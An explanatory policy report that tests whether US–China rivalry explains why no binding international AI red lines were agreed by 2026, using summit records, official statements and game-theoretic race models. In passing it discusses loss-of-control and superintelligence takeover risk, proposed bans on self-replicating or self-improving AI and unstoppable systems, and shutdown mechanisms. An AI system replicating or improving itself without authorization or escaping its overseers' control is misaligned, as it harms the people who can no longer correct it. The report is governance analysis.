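# Does US–China rivalry explain why no binding AI red lines were agreed by 2026?

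## What was asked for, what existed by December 2026, and the explanation to be tested

An AI red line is a prohibition on a specific use or behaviour of artificial intelligence that applies regardless of the benefit of crossing it. In September 2025, a group of scientists, former politicians and civil-society organisations asked governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. As of early December 2026, no binding international agreement prohibited any use or behaviour of AI worldwide. A common explanation is the rivalry between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. On this account, each distrusts the other and believes that restraint means falling behind.

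### What counts as a red line, and what counts as binding

The campaign behind the 2025 appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, gives examples of red lines for both uses and behaviours. A ban on giving an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons restricts a use, because it limits what governments may do with the technology. A ban on systems that deceive people into thinking they are talking to a human also restricts a use. A ban on developing systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorization restricts a behaviour. It limits what the system can do, whoever runs it, so someone has to test the system to find out whether its developer has broken the ban.

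Most AI safety rules are not red lines in this sense, because they let developers proceed once certain conditions are met instead of prohibiting an activity outright. For example, if a law requires a risk assessment before release, the developer may go ahead once the assessment is complete.

A state takes on a binding obligation by consenting to it, normally by signing and ratifying a treaty. A breach then violates international law, and the other parties can hold the state responsible. States that stay out have no obligations under the treaty. UN General Assembly resolutions are not legally binding, as MIA's *UN General Assembly passes first artificial intelligence resolution* (2024) points out, even when all 193 members back them. Summit declarations create no legal obligations either. The UN Security Council can impose binding decisions on every member state, but the United States and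 China can each veto them.

A treaty can be binding without being enforced. The Biological Weapons Convention has bound its parties since 1975, although it has no inspectorate. The absence of AI red lines also doesn't mean that no law applies, because the convention bans biological weapons whatever tools their makers use, including AI. But it places no limit on AI itself.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

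Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines on 22 September 2025 at the UN meeting that marked the organisation's 80th anniversary. According to the campaign's press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), the organisers were the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society (a non-profit that advises governments on AI) and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed by the launch. By July 2026 the campaign counted more than 300 people and more than 90 organisations.

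The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, and former presidents such as Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia. Some work at the companies that a red line would restrain, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. Several are Chinese, including Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and the AI developer Z.ai. Red lines therefore had support in both countries, but the race explanation is about governments, and none of these signatories could commit one.

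In one sentence, the call asks governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 and ensure that the lines are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". It does not specify the lines, and the campaign endorses none in particular, leaving the choice to talks between scientists and diplomats. The call does not use the word "binding", but the press release refers to binding international rules, and the campaign's answers to common questions describe a treaty with a list of prohibitions, auditable verification and an independent oversight body. For verification, the organisers suggest a technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

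The same answers also contain a much more modest plan than an operational agreement with enforcement. Under this plan, by the end of 2026 either the General Assembly would take up a resolution that welcomed red lines and invited negotiations, or ministers from a group of willing states would open negotiations for a treaty. An operational treaty was always unlikely within fifteen months of the launch, so its absence alone is weak evidence about the effect of US–China rivalry. A failure even to open negotiations would be more informative, because a coalition of willing states could have opened them without Washington or Beijing.

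### What existed in early December 2026

The United States and China each led a General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024, and each supported the other's. The Assembly adopted the American resolution, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, without a vote on 21 March (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*). It adopted the Chinese resolution, on helping poorer countries to build and use AI, on 1 July, also without a vote (UN General Assembly, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, 2024). Lederer (2024), in *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*, reported that China was among the 123 co-sponsors of the American resolution and that the Chinese one had over 140 sponsors.

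Neither text contains a red line. The closest passage is in the American resolution, where the Assembly called on states to refrain from using AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights standards (IHRO World, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on AI*, 2024). Both resolutions deal with civilian AI only. On the day the Chinese text passed, Lederer reports, China's ambassador Fu Cong thanked the United States for its positive role and then attacked a proposed US Treasury rule that would restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. So the two governments could agree on AI texts even while they were in dispute over AI investment. But neither had to give up anything it valued in the competition, so both resolutions are consistent with the race explanation.

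In August 2025 the Assembly created two bodies, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance* describes their work as sharing good practice, making national rules fit together better and reporting on major incidents. It also cites a 2024 UN finding that 118 countries belonged to none of the major AI governance initiatives. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found that many of the 2025 conversations on security were still exploratory, with states agreeing on terms and identifying concerns.

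Some prohibitions existed, but none was both legally binding and worldwide. In 2021, all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a non-binding recommendation that calls for a ban on AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. The European Union's AI Act bans a set of applications, but only within the Union. The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, but its terms are broad and name no banned technology. In 2024, the American and Chinese presidents said in a non-binding statement that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The understandings from the Trump–Xi summits of 2026 contain no binding prohibition either.

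Participation in pledges on military AI shrank. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a non-binding pledge with 20 principles, such as human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. Neither the United States nor China signed, according to *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use in Military*, a Reuters report published by Asia Financial. The United States and about 60 other countries, but not China, had endorsed a milder text from an earlier summit in the same series. Rivalry with China began before 2026, so it does not obviously explain why the United States declined to sign this time. Delegates told Reuters that some countries held back because of strained relations between the United States and its European allies.

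On 9 November 2026, nine states and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which Government.nl published. The states were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised common evaluation methods, reports on serious incidents and protected channels for whistleblowers. Developers also promised to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training. This commitment resembles one of the campaign's proposed red lines, a ban on developing systems that nobody can switch off once control is lost, but the declaration contains no such ban. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable and no sanctions.

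Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris text. If the two powers were the only obstacle, one might expect the other states to have gone further without them, but they did not. France, Britain and Japan may also fear falling behind, or they may have seen no point in a ban that the leading powers would ignore. That fear would need a wider explanation than US–China rivalry, and such doubts did not stop other states from concluding the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 without the largest military powers.

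Two weeks later the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states there to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026) reported more exactly that he asked states to "begin discussions". In a video message to the summit, French president Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state and government had signed the "Paris Call", apparently the same text as the declaration of 9 November, and proposed making acceptance of its principles a condition of market access. On 24 November Guterres told the Security Council that negotiations on a binding instrument for lethal autonomous weapons should start urgently, according to Xinhua's *UN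 chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), so neither the instrument nor negotiations on it existed by then.

The latest sign that no global agreement on AI safety existed comes from 1 December, when EU ministers called for one and Hungary's technology minister wanted the Union to initiate it, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, which cites a Politico report. They were responding to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. His proposals included limits on using AI to build more advanced AI and a compulsory pause of 60 to 90 days after training each new frontier model, according to Charter 97's *В ЕС предложили заключить глобальное соглашение о безопасности ИИ* (2026).

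Four weeks of the year still remained. That was too short for governments to draft, sign and ratify a treaty, but long enough for a resolution or a ministerial statement that opens negotiations. The General Assembly does adopt such texts late in the year. Bruun and colleagues, for example, date its 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons to 1 December. The campaign's larger goal was therefore out of reach, but its modest one was still possible, if unlikely.

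### The race explanation in two versions

Journalists often mention the race explanation in passing, without arguing for it. Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*, a repost of an AFP report from Bridgetown, describes international regulation as "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China seek the upper hand in research. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, made a similar point more carefully at the summit in Spain. He spoke of a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits on military AI but do not want to limit themselves relative to their adversaries. He named Russia as well as China and was talking about governments in general, so his remark supports the mechanism more than a claim about Washington and Beijing in particular.

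According to the race explanation, no binding AI red lines were agreed because the US and Chinese governments do not trust each other to keep an agreement, and each believes that whoever accepts a limit will fall behind.

In the strong version of the explanation, these attitudes are enough to prevent agreement. As long as both powers hold them, neither will accept a binding prohibition, no matter how precise its wording, how seriously both take the danger or how long diplomats have to negotiate. In the weak version, the attitudes made agreement less likely, but so did other obstacles, and without those a red line might have been agreed despite the rivalry.

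Evidence of another obstacle does not refute the strong version, because two causes can each be enough to produce the same result. A better test is a case in which two powers distrusted each other just as deeply, cared just as much about the capability at stake, and still accepted binding limits. A second test is whether states also failed to agree on prohibitions that would have disadvantaged neither side in the competition. The strong version has to explain every missing red line, including these, and fear of falling behind cannot explain the absence of a ban that would have put nobody behind.

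The weak version, that rivalry contributed, has the opposite problem of being compatible with almost any history. It is informative only with an estimate of how much rivalry contributed. If agreement was consistently harder to reach on capabilities that were more valuable to the US and China, that would be good evidence that rivalry contributed a lot.

The Global Call's organisers have argued from the start that red lines are the minimum states can agree on, because even rivals share an interest in avoiding disasters that would cross their borders. On that view, states should have been able to agree despite the rivalry, so something else must help explain why they did not.

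There are several possible explanations. Governments may disagree about how serious the risk is. The proposed prohibitions may be too vague or impossible to check. Companies and governments have a great deal of money at stake, and many poorer countries care more about access to AI than about limits on it. No coalition of states has taken the lead, and no catastrophe has forced governments to act. Fifteen months may also have been too short a time to reach an agreement.

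Eight cases can help separate these causes from rivalry. Two concern the governments' own conduct: the reasons officials gave for refusing limits, and who promoted the race argument and whether policy followed it. Four concern attempts at agreement on AI: the US–China talks that led to the nuclear statement of 2024, the summits of 2026, the long negotiations on autonomous weapons, and prohibitions that would have required little sacrifice but still failed. The other two, US–Soviet arms control and US–China cooperation on climate and drugs, show what rivals have managed outside AI. For each case, this report compares what the race explanation predicts with what happened. The official statements need the most caution, because a government that dislikes regulation for commercial reasons may find it convenient to blame its rival.

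## How fear of falling behind can block an agreement both sides want

Two governments can want the same agreement, know it would benefit both, and still fail to reach it. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis traced such failures to the lack of any authority above states that could enforce a bargain. A government that keeps its word while its rival cheats may end up worse off than if neither had promised anything. The race explanation applies this reasoning to AI. How well it applies depends on how much a government would gain by cheating and how much it would lose if its rival cheated.

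### The security dilemma

Many steps that make one state safer make another less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open. The same navy could raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies, so Germany had reason to fear it whatever Britain intended. When Germany built a powerful fleet, the British concluded that it could only be meant for use against them. This problem is called the security dilemma, and it can produce an arms race between states that would both prefer to leave things as they are.

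According to Jervis, the strongest driver of the dilemma is the fear of being exploited, which depends on what a state would lose if it showed restraint and its rival did not. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, but one that might not survive has to act first. Americans argued over the hydrogen bomb in these terms. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country had a wide enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would make catastrophe all but certain. The debate about AI also depends on how much harm a rival's lead would do. If the damage would be limited, a government can accept a ban and respond to cheating once it finds out, but if the lead would be permanent, it may find out too late.

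Two conditions determine how severe the dilemma is. One is whether offence has the advantage, meaning that it is easier to destroy a rival's forces and take its territory than to protect one's own. If it does, a state has to respond strongly to every increase in a rival's arms, and in a crisis it has reason to strike first. When defence has the advantage, a state can restore its safety with a smaller increase than its rival's, so arms races tend to fade out. What governments believe about this balance matters as much as the balance itself. Before 1914, European governments armed and formed alliances because they expected short wars that the attacker would win, but once war began, trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage.

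The other condition is whether states can tell offensive measures from defensive ones. If they can, a state can protect itself without alarming its neighbours, and a treaty can ban the threatening weapons and allow the rest. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argued that a state can safely prove it means no harm only if offence and defence are distinct and also neither has the advantage. If defence has a clear advantage, even aggressive states will build defences, so a peaceful state has to make large concessions to show that it is different.

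### Applying the two conditions to AI

Experts disagree about whether advanced AI would favour the attacker. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists the main worries. AI might help invent new biological weapons, find an adversary's missile submarines, or run a missile defence that stops every missile. The last two would matter most to the United States and China, because each relies on the threat of nuclear retaliation to deter the other.

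Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, reach no common view on this. One contributor, the political scientist James Fearon, argues that even a very capable AI could not deliver a reliable disarming strike, because nobody could test such an attack under real conditions and the defender could use decoys, random movements and computers with no network connection. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, points out that a government may act on its fear of such a strike even if the strike is impossible. The race explanation can therefore hold even if Fearon is right, but it needs evidence that officials in both Washington and Beijing have this fear.

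Most of the same contributors are pessimistic about telling offensive from defensive AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are closely connected and often work in the same way, so inspectors would need access to military and commercial secrets. In *The Manhattan Trap*, however, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a state project to build superintelligence would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. That is hard to reconcile with how companies pursue superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chief executive of Alibaba, an internet company with ordinary customers, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Katzke and Futerman's claim may still hold for a dedicated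 government programme, which is the case they had in mind.

The two conditions also apply differently to different red lines on the campaign's list. Self-improving systems are the capability each power would most fear in the other's hands, so the security dilemma is a reason to refuse a ban on developing them. It is hardly any reason to refuse a ban on AI that passes itself off as human, because such a ban has almost no bearing on who could attack whom.

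### Two games with different obstacles

Game theorists study choices like these by ranking the possible outcomes for each side. In the tables below, 4 is a government's best outcome and 1 is its worst. The American rank comes first in each cell and the Chinese rank second.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China shows restraint | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States shows restraint | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

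| Trust game | China shows restraint | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States shows restraint | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| United States races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The only difference is whether a government would rather exploit the other side's restraint or share in it.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other side does. If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. The same is true for China, so both race and get 2 each, although both would have got 3 if they had held back. This result doesn't depend on distrust, because each side would prefer to break an agreement even if it were certain that the other would keep it.

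In the trust game, a government that expects the other side to hold back does better by holding back too, since it gets 4 that way and only 3 by racing. It races only if it expects the other to race. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each government expects of the other. Jervis illustrates this with hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a rabbit. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who doubts that the others will stay will chase the rabbit himself. If he voices his doubts, the others have more reason to expect him to leave.

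In the trust game, distrust alone can therefore block an agreement, and anything that removes the distrust, such as inspections that show compliance, makes the agreement possible. In a prisoner's dilemma, inspections help only if the side that catches the other cheating can impose a loss larger than the gain from cheating. It can do so if the two sides expect to keep dealing with each other indefinitely, which is why Jervis treated the repeated prisoner's dilemma much like the stag hunt. But if the first country to build some decisive technology wins permanently, the other side can't impose that loss afterward.

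People often use "prisoner's dilemma" for both situations. The Dutch defence minister used the term in Spain to describe a situation that fits either table. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, uses the strict definition and argues that the AI race does not meet it. The race explanation is ambiguous in the same way. If the two governments only distrust each other, they are in a trust game, and good verification should produce agreements. But if each would try to win even against a rival that kept its word, verification will achieve much less.

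### A model in which either game can arise

Roussel and colleagues built a model that shows when two states are in one game or the other. Their May 2026 preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025. One line of the derivation contains a misprint, but the final formulas follow from the assumptions.

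Two states compete to build superintelligence, and each chooses once, either to race or to pause. Five quantities determine the payoffs:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in things like computing power, research progress and wealth. At parity it is 0.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, so with W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
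- The cost of lost control, C, is the harm from a superintelligence that nobody controls, relative to the value of a safe victory. Both states suffer it, whoever built the system.
- The safety level, s, is the chance that the winner keeps control of its system. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races.
- Uncertainty, σ, determines how reliably an advantage turns into victory. When σ is close to 0, the smallest advantage decides the race.

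A safety level of 0.85 means a 15% chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins. This figure is a rough judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes this severe. Typical forecasts of outright extinction were closer to 5%.

Racing also makes a state faster, which the model represents as B = (1 − s)/σ. When the two states are level, each has an even chance of winning if both race or both pause. With σ = 0.2, B is 0.75, and a state that races while its rival pauses wins about 68% of the time.

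Two thresholds follow. Let P be a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice. If the rival pauses, pausing is at least as good as racing when

$$C \ge \frac{W}{1-s}\,(1-e^{-B})(1-P)-1$$

and if the rival races, pausing is at least as good when

$$C \ge \frac{sW}{1-s}\,(e^{B}-1)(1-P)-1$$

Take two equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.2. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe victory, which is worth 0.5. A state that races against a pausing rival gets about 0.68 × (0.85 − 0.15C), because it wins more often but loses control in 15% of its victories. The two payoffs are equal when C is about 0.76. Against a racing rival, the corresponding value is about 2.16. Here are the payoffs for one value of C below both thresholds, one between them and one above both:

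| C | Both pause | Race while rival pauses | Both race | Pause while rival races | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.350 | 0.270 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.475 | 0.275 | 0.219 | Trust game |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.272 | −0.025 | 0.015 | Each pauses regardless |

Roussel and colleagues call these three "worlds" Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. Both states would rather pause together than race together in all three rows, but at C = 0.5 they still race.

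Within the middle range, the trust needed for a pause depends heavily on C. By the paper's formulas, at C = 1 a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 70% likely to pause too. The required likelihood falls to about 30% at C = 1.5 and about 6% at C = 2. Moderate distrust can therefore block a pause near the lower threshold, but even deep distrust often would not block one near the upper threshold.

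The thresholds are sensitive to the other quantities. With σ = 0.1, they rise to about 1.59 and 8.86, because speed then matters more and a racing state beats a pausing rival about 82% of the time. If W also falls to 0.7, the thresholds drop to about 0.81 and 5.91.

The fourth world, Subversion, can arise when one state is ahead. Suppose that W = 1, σ = 0.2 and C = 1, and that the leader would win 73% of the time if both states made the same choice. The leader does best to pause whatever the laggard does, since it would still win about 56% of the time if the laggard raced. The laggard does best to race. It is therefore the obstacle to a ban, since the leader would pause even without a promise from its rival.

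Whether a government pauses depends heavily on how it compares lost control with defeat. With W = 1, C = 0 means it considers them equally bad. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might reason this way about AI, as some did in the Cold War when they said "Better dead than Red". But a government that regarded lost control as ten times as bad as a safe victory is good would be above every threshold given so far, so it would pause even while its rival raced.

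Doubts about the danger can also keep a race going. The paper assumes that a state can reduce its risk only by going more slowly. If racing instead brought the same speed at a risk of just 1%, the thresholds with σ = 0.2 would be about 25 and 54. A government that thinks the risk is tiny may therefore race against a rival it fears only moderately. Rivalry is still part of the reason, since there would be no race without a rival, but a different view of the risk would be enough to change the decision.

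The amount of speed a ban gives up matters even more. Suppose a ban gives up none, so that B = 0, while a state that ignores it still runs a 15% risk. This departs from the paper, where B and s move together. Since e⁰ = 1, the bracket containing B becomes zero in both formulas, and both thresholds fall to −1. Restraint is then the best choice for any C of zero or more, whatever the rival does and however little either side trusts the other, because ignoring the ban would add danger without adding speed. Fear of falling behind is therefore no reason to refuse a ban that deprives neither power of a capability it values in the competition.

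The model doesn't cover a red line that permanently prohibits superintelligence, which would deny the prize to both states. In its formulas, one of the two states always wins, even if both pause, so "pausing" amounts to building superintelligence slowly and safely. Because a win is guaranteed, σ also can't really stand for doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, although the paper describes it that way.

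Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful, which would make a moratorium more likely. They cite open letters and polls from 2023, the first AI safety summit and the national safety institutes that followed it. This is good evidence that researchers and the public were concerned, and that governments were somewhat concerned up to 2024, but it is weaker evidence about the present. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, find that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would pursue the goals its makers intended.

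### Where other analyses disagree

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the first formal model of such a race, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. In it, competing teams choose how much safety to give up for speed. According to Roussel and colleagues, the model shows that disaster is more likely when teams know a lot about each other's progress, and that additional competitors increase the danger. Roussel and colleagues arrived at the trust game by changing two of the model's assumptions. They allowed a disaster to be worse than losing the race, and they had each state choose between two policies instead of picking a level of safety from a continuous range.

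The finding about information complicates the case for verification, because inspectors who confirm that a rival is keeping an agreement may also reveal that the race is close, which is when the temptation to cut corners is strongest. Sarah Kreps, in the collection from RAND and Perry World House, holds nearly the opposite view. She thinks uncertainty about what rivals can do is the main source of danger, and that a fast but transparent race might be more stable than a slow and obscure one. The two positions are compatible if inspectors can check compliance without measuring progress, but that would be hard for any inspection system.

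In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 report from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon model two identical countries that want to build AGI. Each chooses between a baseline programme and an accelerated one that takes less care over risks. The countries are more likely to accelerate if the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk of haste. If the perceived risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

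Despite the title, these results leave room for a trust game. Abraham and colleagues describe a situation in which either country would lose out by changing course alone, although both would gain by changing course together. That is true of the prisoner's dilemma, but also of a trust game in which both sides expect the worst. Their model also assumes that one of the two countries will certainly build AGI so, like that of Roussel and colleagues, it covers how fast and how carefully to proceed, without the option of a ban.

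Katzke and Futerman reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the race to superintelligence. They start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. They argue that a rival would then have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system strong enough to defeat a superpower's military would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would have enough power to end democratic government at home. They conclude that informed states would prefer mutual restraint to a race, and would race only if they expected others to.

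In Roussel and colleagues' terms, this argument links W, the winner's advantage, to C, the cost of lost control. A technology with a very high W would also have a very high C, which would rule out the combination that produces a prisoner's dilemma. But the link is plausible only for superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman themselves say the dominant American view in 2024 was that the country should keep a general technological lead over China, which doesn't depend on a decisive breakthrough. A government that sees AI as a source of economic and military strength, with moderate gains and moderate dangers, could still be in a prisoner's dilemma. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses a different formal model to reach a more cautious version of the same conclusion, that shared dangers accumulating over time could create the conditions for cooperation.

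Rendall and colleagues describe a "triple risk" of being overtaken, starting a war and losing control of AI. They argue without a formal model, and they are less confident than Katzke and Futerman on two points. They doubt that a state would launch a preventive war over AI, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and the two states most likely to fight such a war both have nuclear weapons. They also doubt that a ban on superintelligence would last, because better algorithms may eventually let people build it on widely available hardware. They put more hope in joint safety research, which requires neither side to stop.

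Rendall and colleagues also answer the best-known argument for racing, which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made in 2024. He argued that the United States could use part of a healthy lead to make superintelligence safe and then negotiate from strength. They reply that this assumes China would not attack first and that Washington would actually use its lead for safety. Their reply shows that the plan is risky, but it doesn't rule out a government sincerely believing in it, which is all the race explanation requires.

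### What two-player models leave out

Roussel and colleagues treat the United States and China as two single-minded players. This makes the mathematics manageable but, as they acknowledge, leaves out most of the people who decide. An American president, for example, has to win elections, and a policy that helps with that may harm the country in the long run. The model also assumes that both governments assess the danger in the same way. If only one takes it seriously, they may fail to agree even though each would keep its word.

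A role-playing exercise called Intelligence Rising includes some of what the models omit. Its participants play governments and technology companies that compete to build transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) summarises 43 games from 2020 to 2024. In these games, companies tended to emphasise safety to governments but often neglected it internally. Espionage was common, and several teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time. Even when players had agreed to slow down, they found it difficult to trust each other, and deception was common. The findings rest on three facilitators' recollections of people playing roles, so they are more useful as a list of things to look for than as a forecast of how governments behave.

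Companies matter most for the race explanation. A firm that would lose money under a ban has reason to warn about China whether or not the government fears China, and a two-player model can't separate the firm's motive from the government's. Espionage also matters, because if each side can steal the other's advances, a lead won't last and is worth less. A two-player model also can't show what the other 190 or so states could agree among themselves.

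### Five predictions

If the strong version of the race explanation is right, the following should be true.

1. Officials in both capitals give the race as their reason for refusing limits, and they act on it. A government that really believes a rival's lead would be intolerable should also avoid helping that rival to catch up, even when helping is profitable.

2. Bans fail when they would cost a valued capability and nobody can check compliance. Nearly every other explanation also predicts this, so such failures lend the race explanation little support. It is more informative to see what happens when compliance becomes easier to check. If distrust was the obstacle, costly bans should then do better. If they don't, the governments may be in a prisoner's dilemma, or something other than rivalry may be stopping them.

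3. Bans that cost neither power anything succeed. This follows from the case with B = 0, in which restraint is best however hostile the rival. A government might not bother to negotiate a ban on something that neither side wants to do. But a ban that fails for that reason has failed through indifference, and rivalry does not explain it.

4. Equally intense rivalry blocks comparable agreements in other fields. Besides equal distrust and equal stakes, a fair comparison requires that undetected cheating would do similar harm. The arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union are the obvious candidates for a counterexample.

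5. States outside the rivalry can agree among themselves. A country that is not competing for the lead loses little by promising not to build systems that it was never going to build. It might still see no point in promising alone, so a failure here counts against the strong version less heavily than the failure of a costless ban between the two powers themselves.

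## The reasons Washington and Beijing gave for not accepting binding limits, 2025–2026

If the race explanation is right, officials in both capitals should have refused limits because they feared falling behind. American officials often gave this reason, but mostly when arguing against rules for American companies. Their main objection to international limits was that no international body should have authority over AI, an objection that doesn't depend on having a rival. Chinese officials said they wanted international rules, and they accused the United States of using AI safety as a pretext for holding China back.

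### The race as a reason against American rules

The White House published the Trump administration's AI strategy, *America's AI Action Plan*, in July 2025. It opens with the claim that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", and that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. (The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reprints the passage in *Noteworthy* (2025).) The plan's measures begin with "removing red tape and onerous regulation". Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative in a statement quoted in Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to ‘win AI race’*.

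Dominance is a more ambitious goal than not falling behind. If the administration meant the word literally, it was in the prisoner's dilemma rather than the trust game, and proof that China was keeping an agreement would not have been enough to bring the United States in. But the administration may have meant something weaker. Much of the plan is about getting other countries to adopt American chips, models and standards, and in that context "dominance" could mean little more than market share.

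Trump made the argument most bluntly in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. Two days later Trump wrote on social media that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and that only China was happy about it (AP, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails*, 2026). In the same post he wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies, according to the conservative site RedState's *Trump: 'Sick Conspiracy' Against AI and Data Centers Only Helps China* (2026).

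Trump's objection that the United States would fall behind applied to a slowdown by the United States alone, which neither Amodei nor Altman had asked for. Amodei had written that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", according to AP's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), and Altman wanted the government's help with international coordination. A slowdown that bound both countries would not in itself put the United States behind. Refusing one on Trump's grounds also requires believing that China would cheat, or that the United States would lose by slowing down while it was ahead. Trump argued neither point in his reported remarks.

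By November Trump had softened. In an interview with the columnist Ross Douthat for the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, broadcast on 8 November, he said "I don't mind guardrails" and offered to work on them with the Democrats, who had just won the midterm elections. But he did not want regulations that would put the country in "a deep second position" behind China, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. He added that China had no guardrails. In September he had told Fox News that "President Xi is the guardrail", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump defends US AI guardrails, cites Anthropic blacklist*. China has regulated public generative AI services since 2023, but what Trump believed matters more for the race explanation.

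Trump also doubted that the danger was serious. Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* reports that when Douthat mentioned industry leaders who see a 10% chance that AI destroys humanity, Trump replied that China would have the technology anyway and that the risk was manageable and less real than people claimed. He had gone further in September, in a phone call with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference. "The whole thing is a hoax," he said of the idea that AI would take over, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*.

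Trump's remarks combine a large advantage for the winner with a small risk of losing control. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, that combination produces a prisoner's dilemma. But his view of the risk is a belief about the technology, unrelated to China.

### Why American officials rejected international limits

The UN Security Council debated AI on 24 September 2025, two days after the launch of the Global Call. Yoshua Bengio, one of the experts who briefed the Council, described the appeal for red lines and said that agreements would need to be verifiable because countries may not trust each other. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke for the United States and said, according to the UN's automatic transcript, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control".

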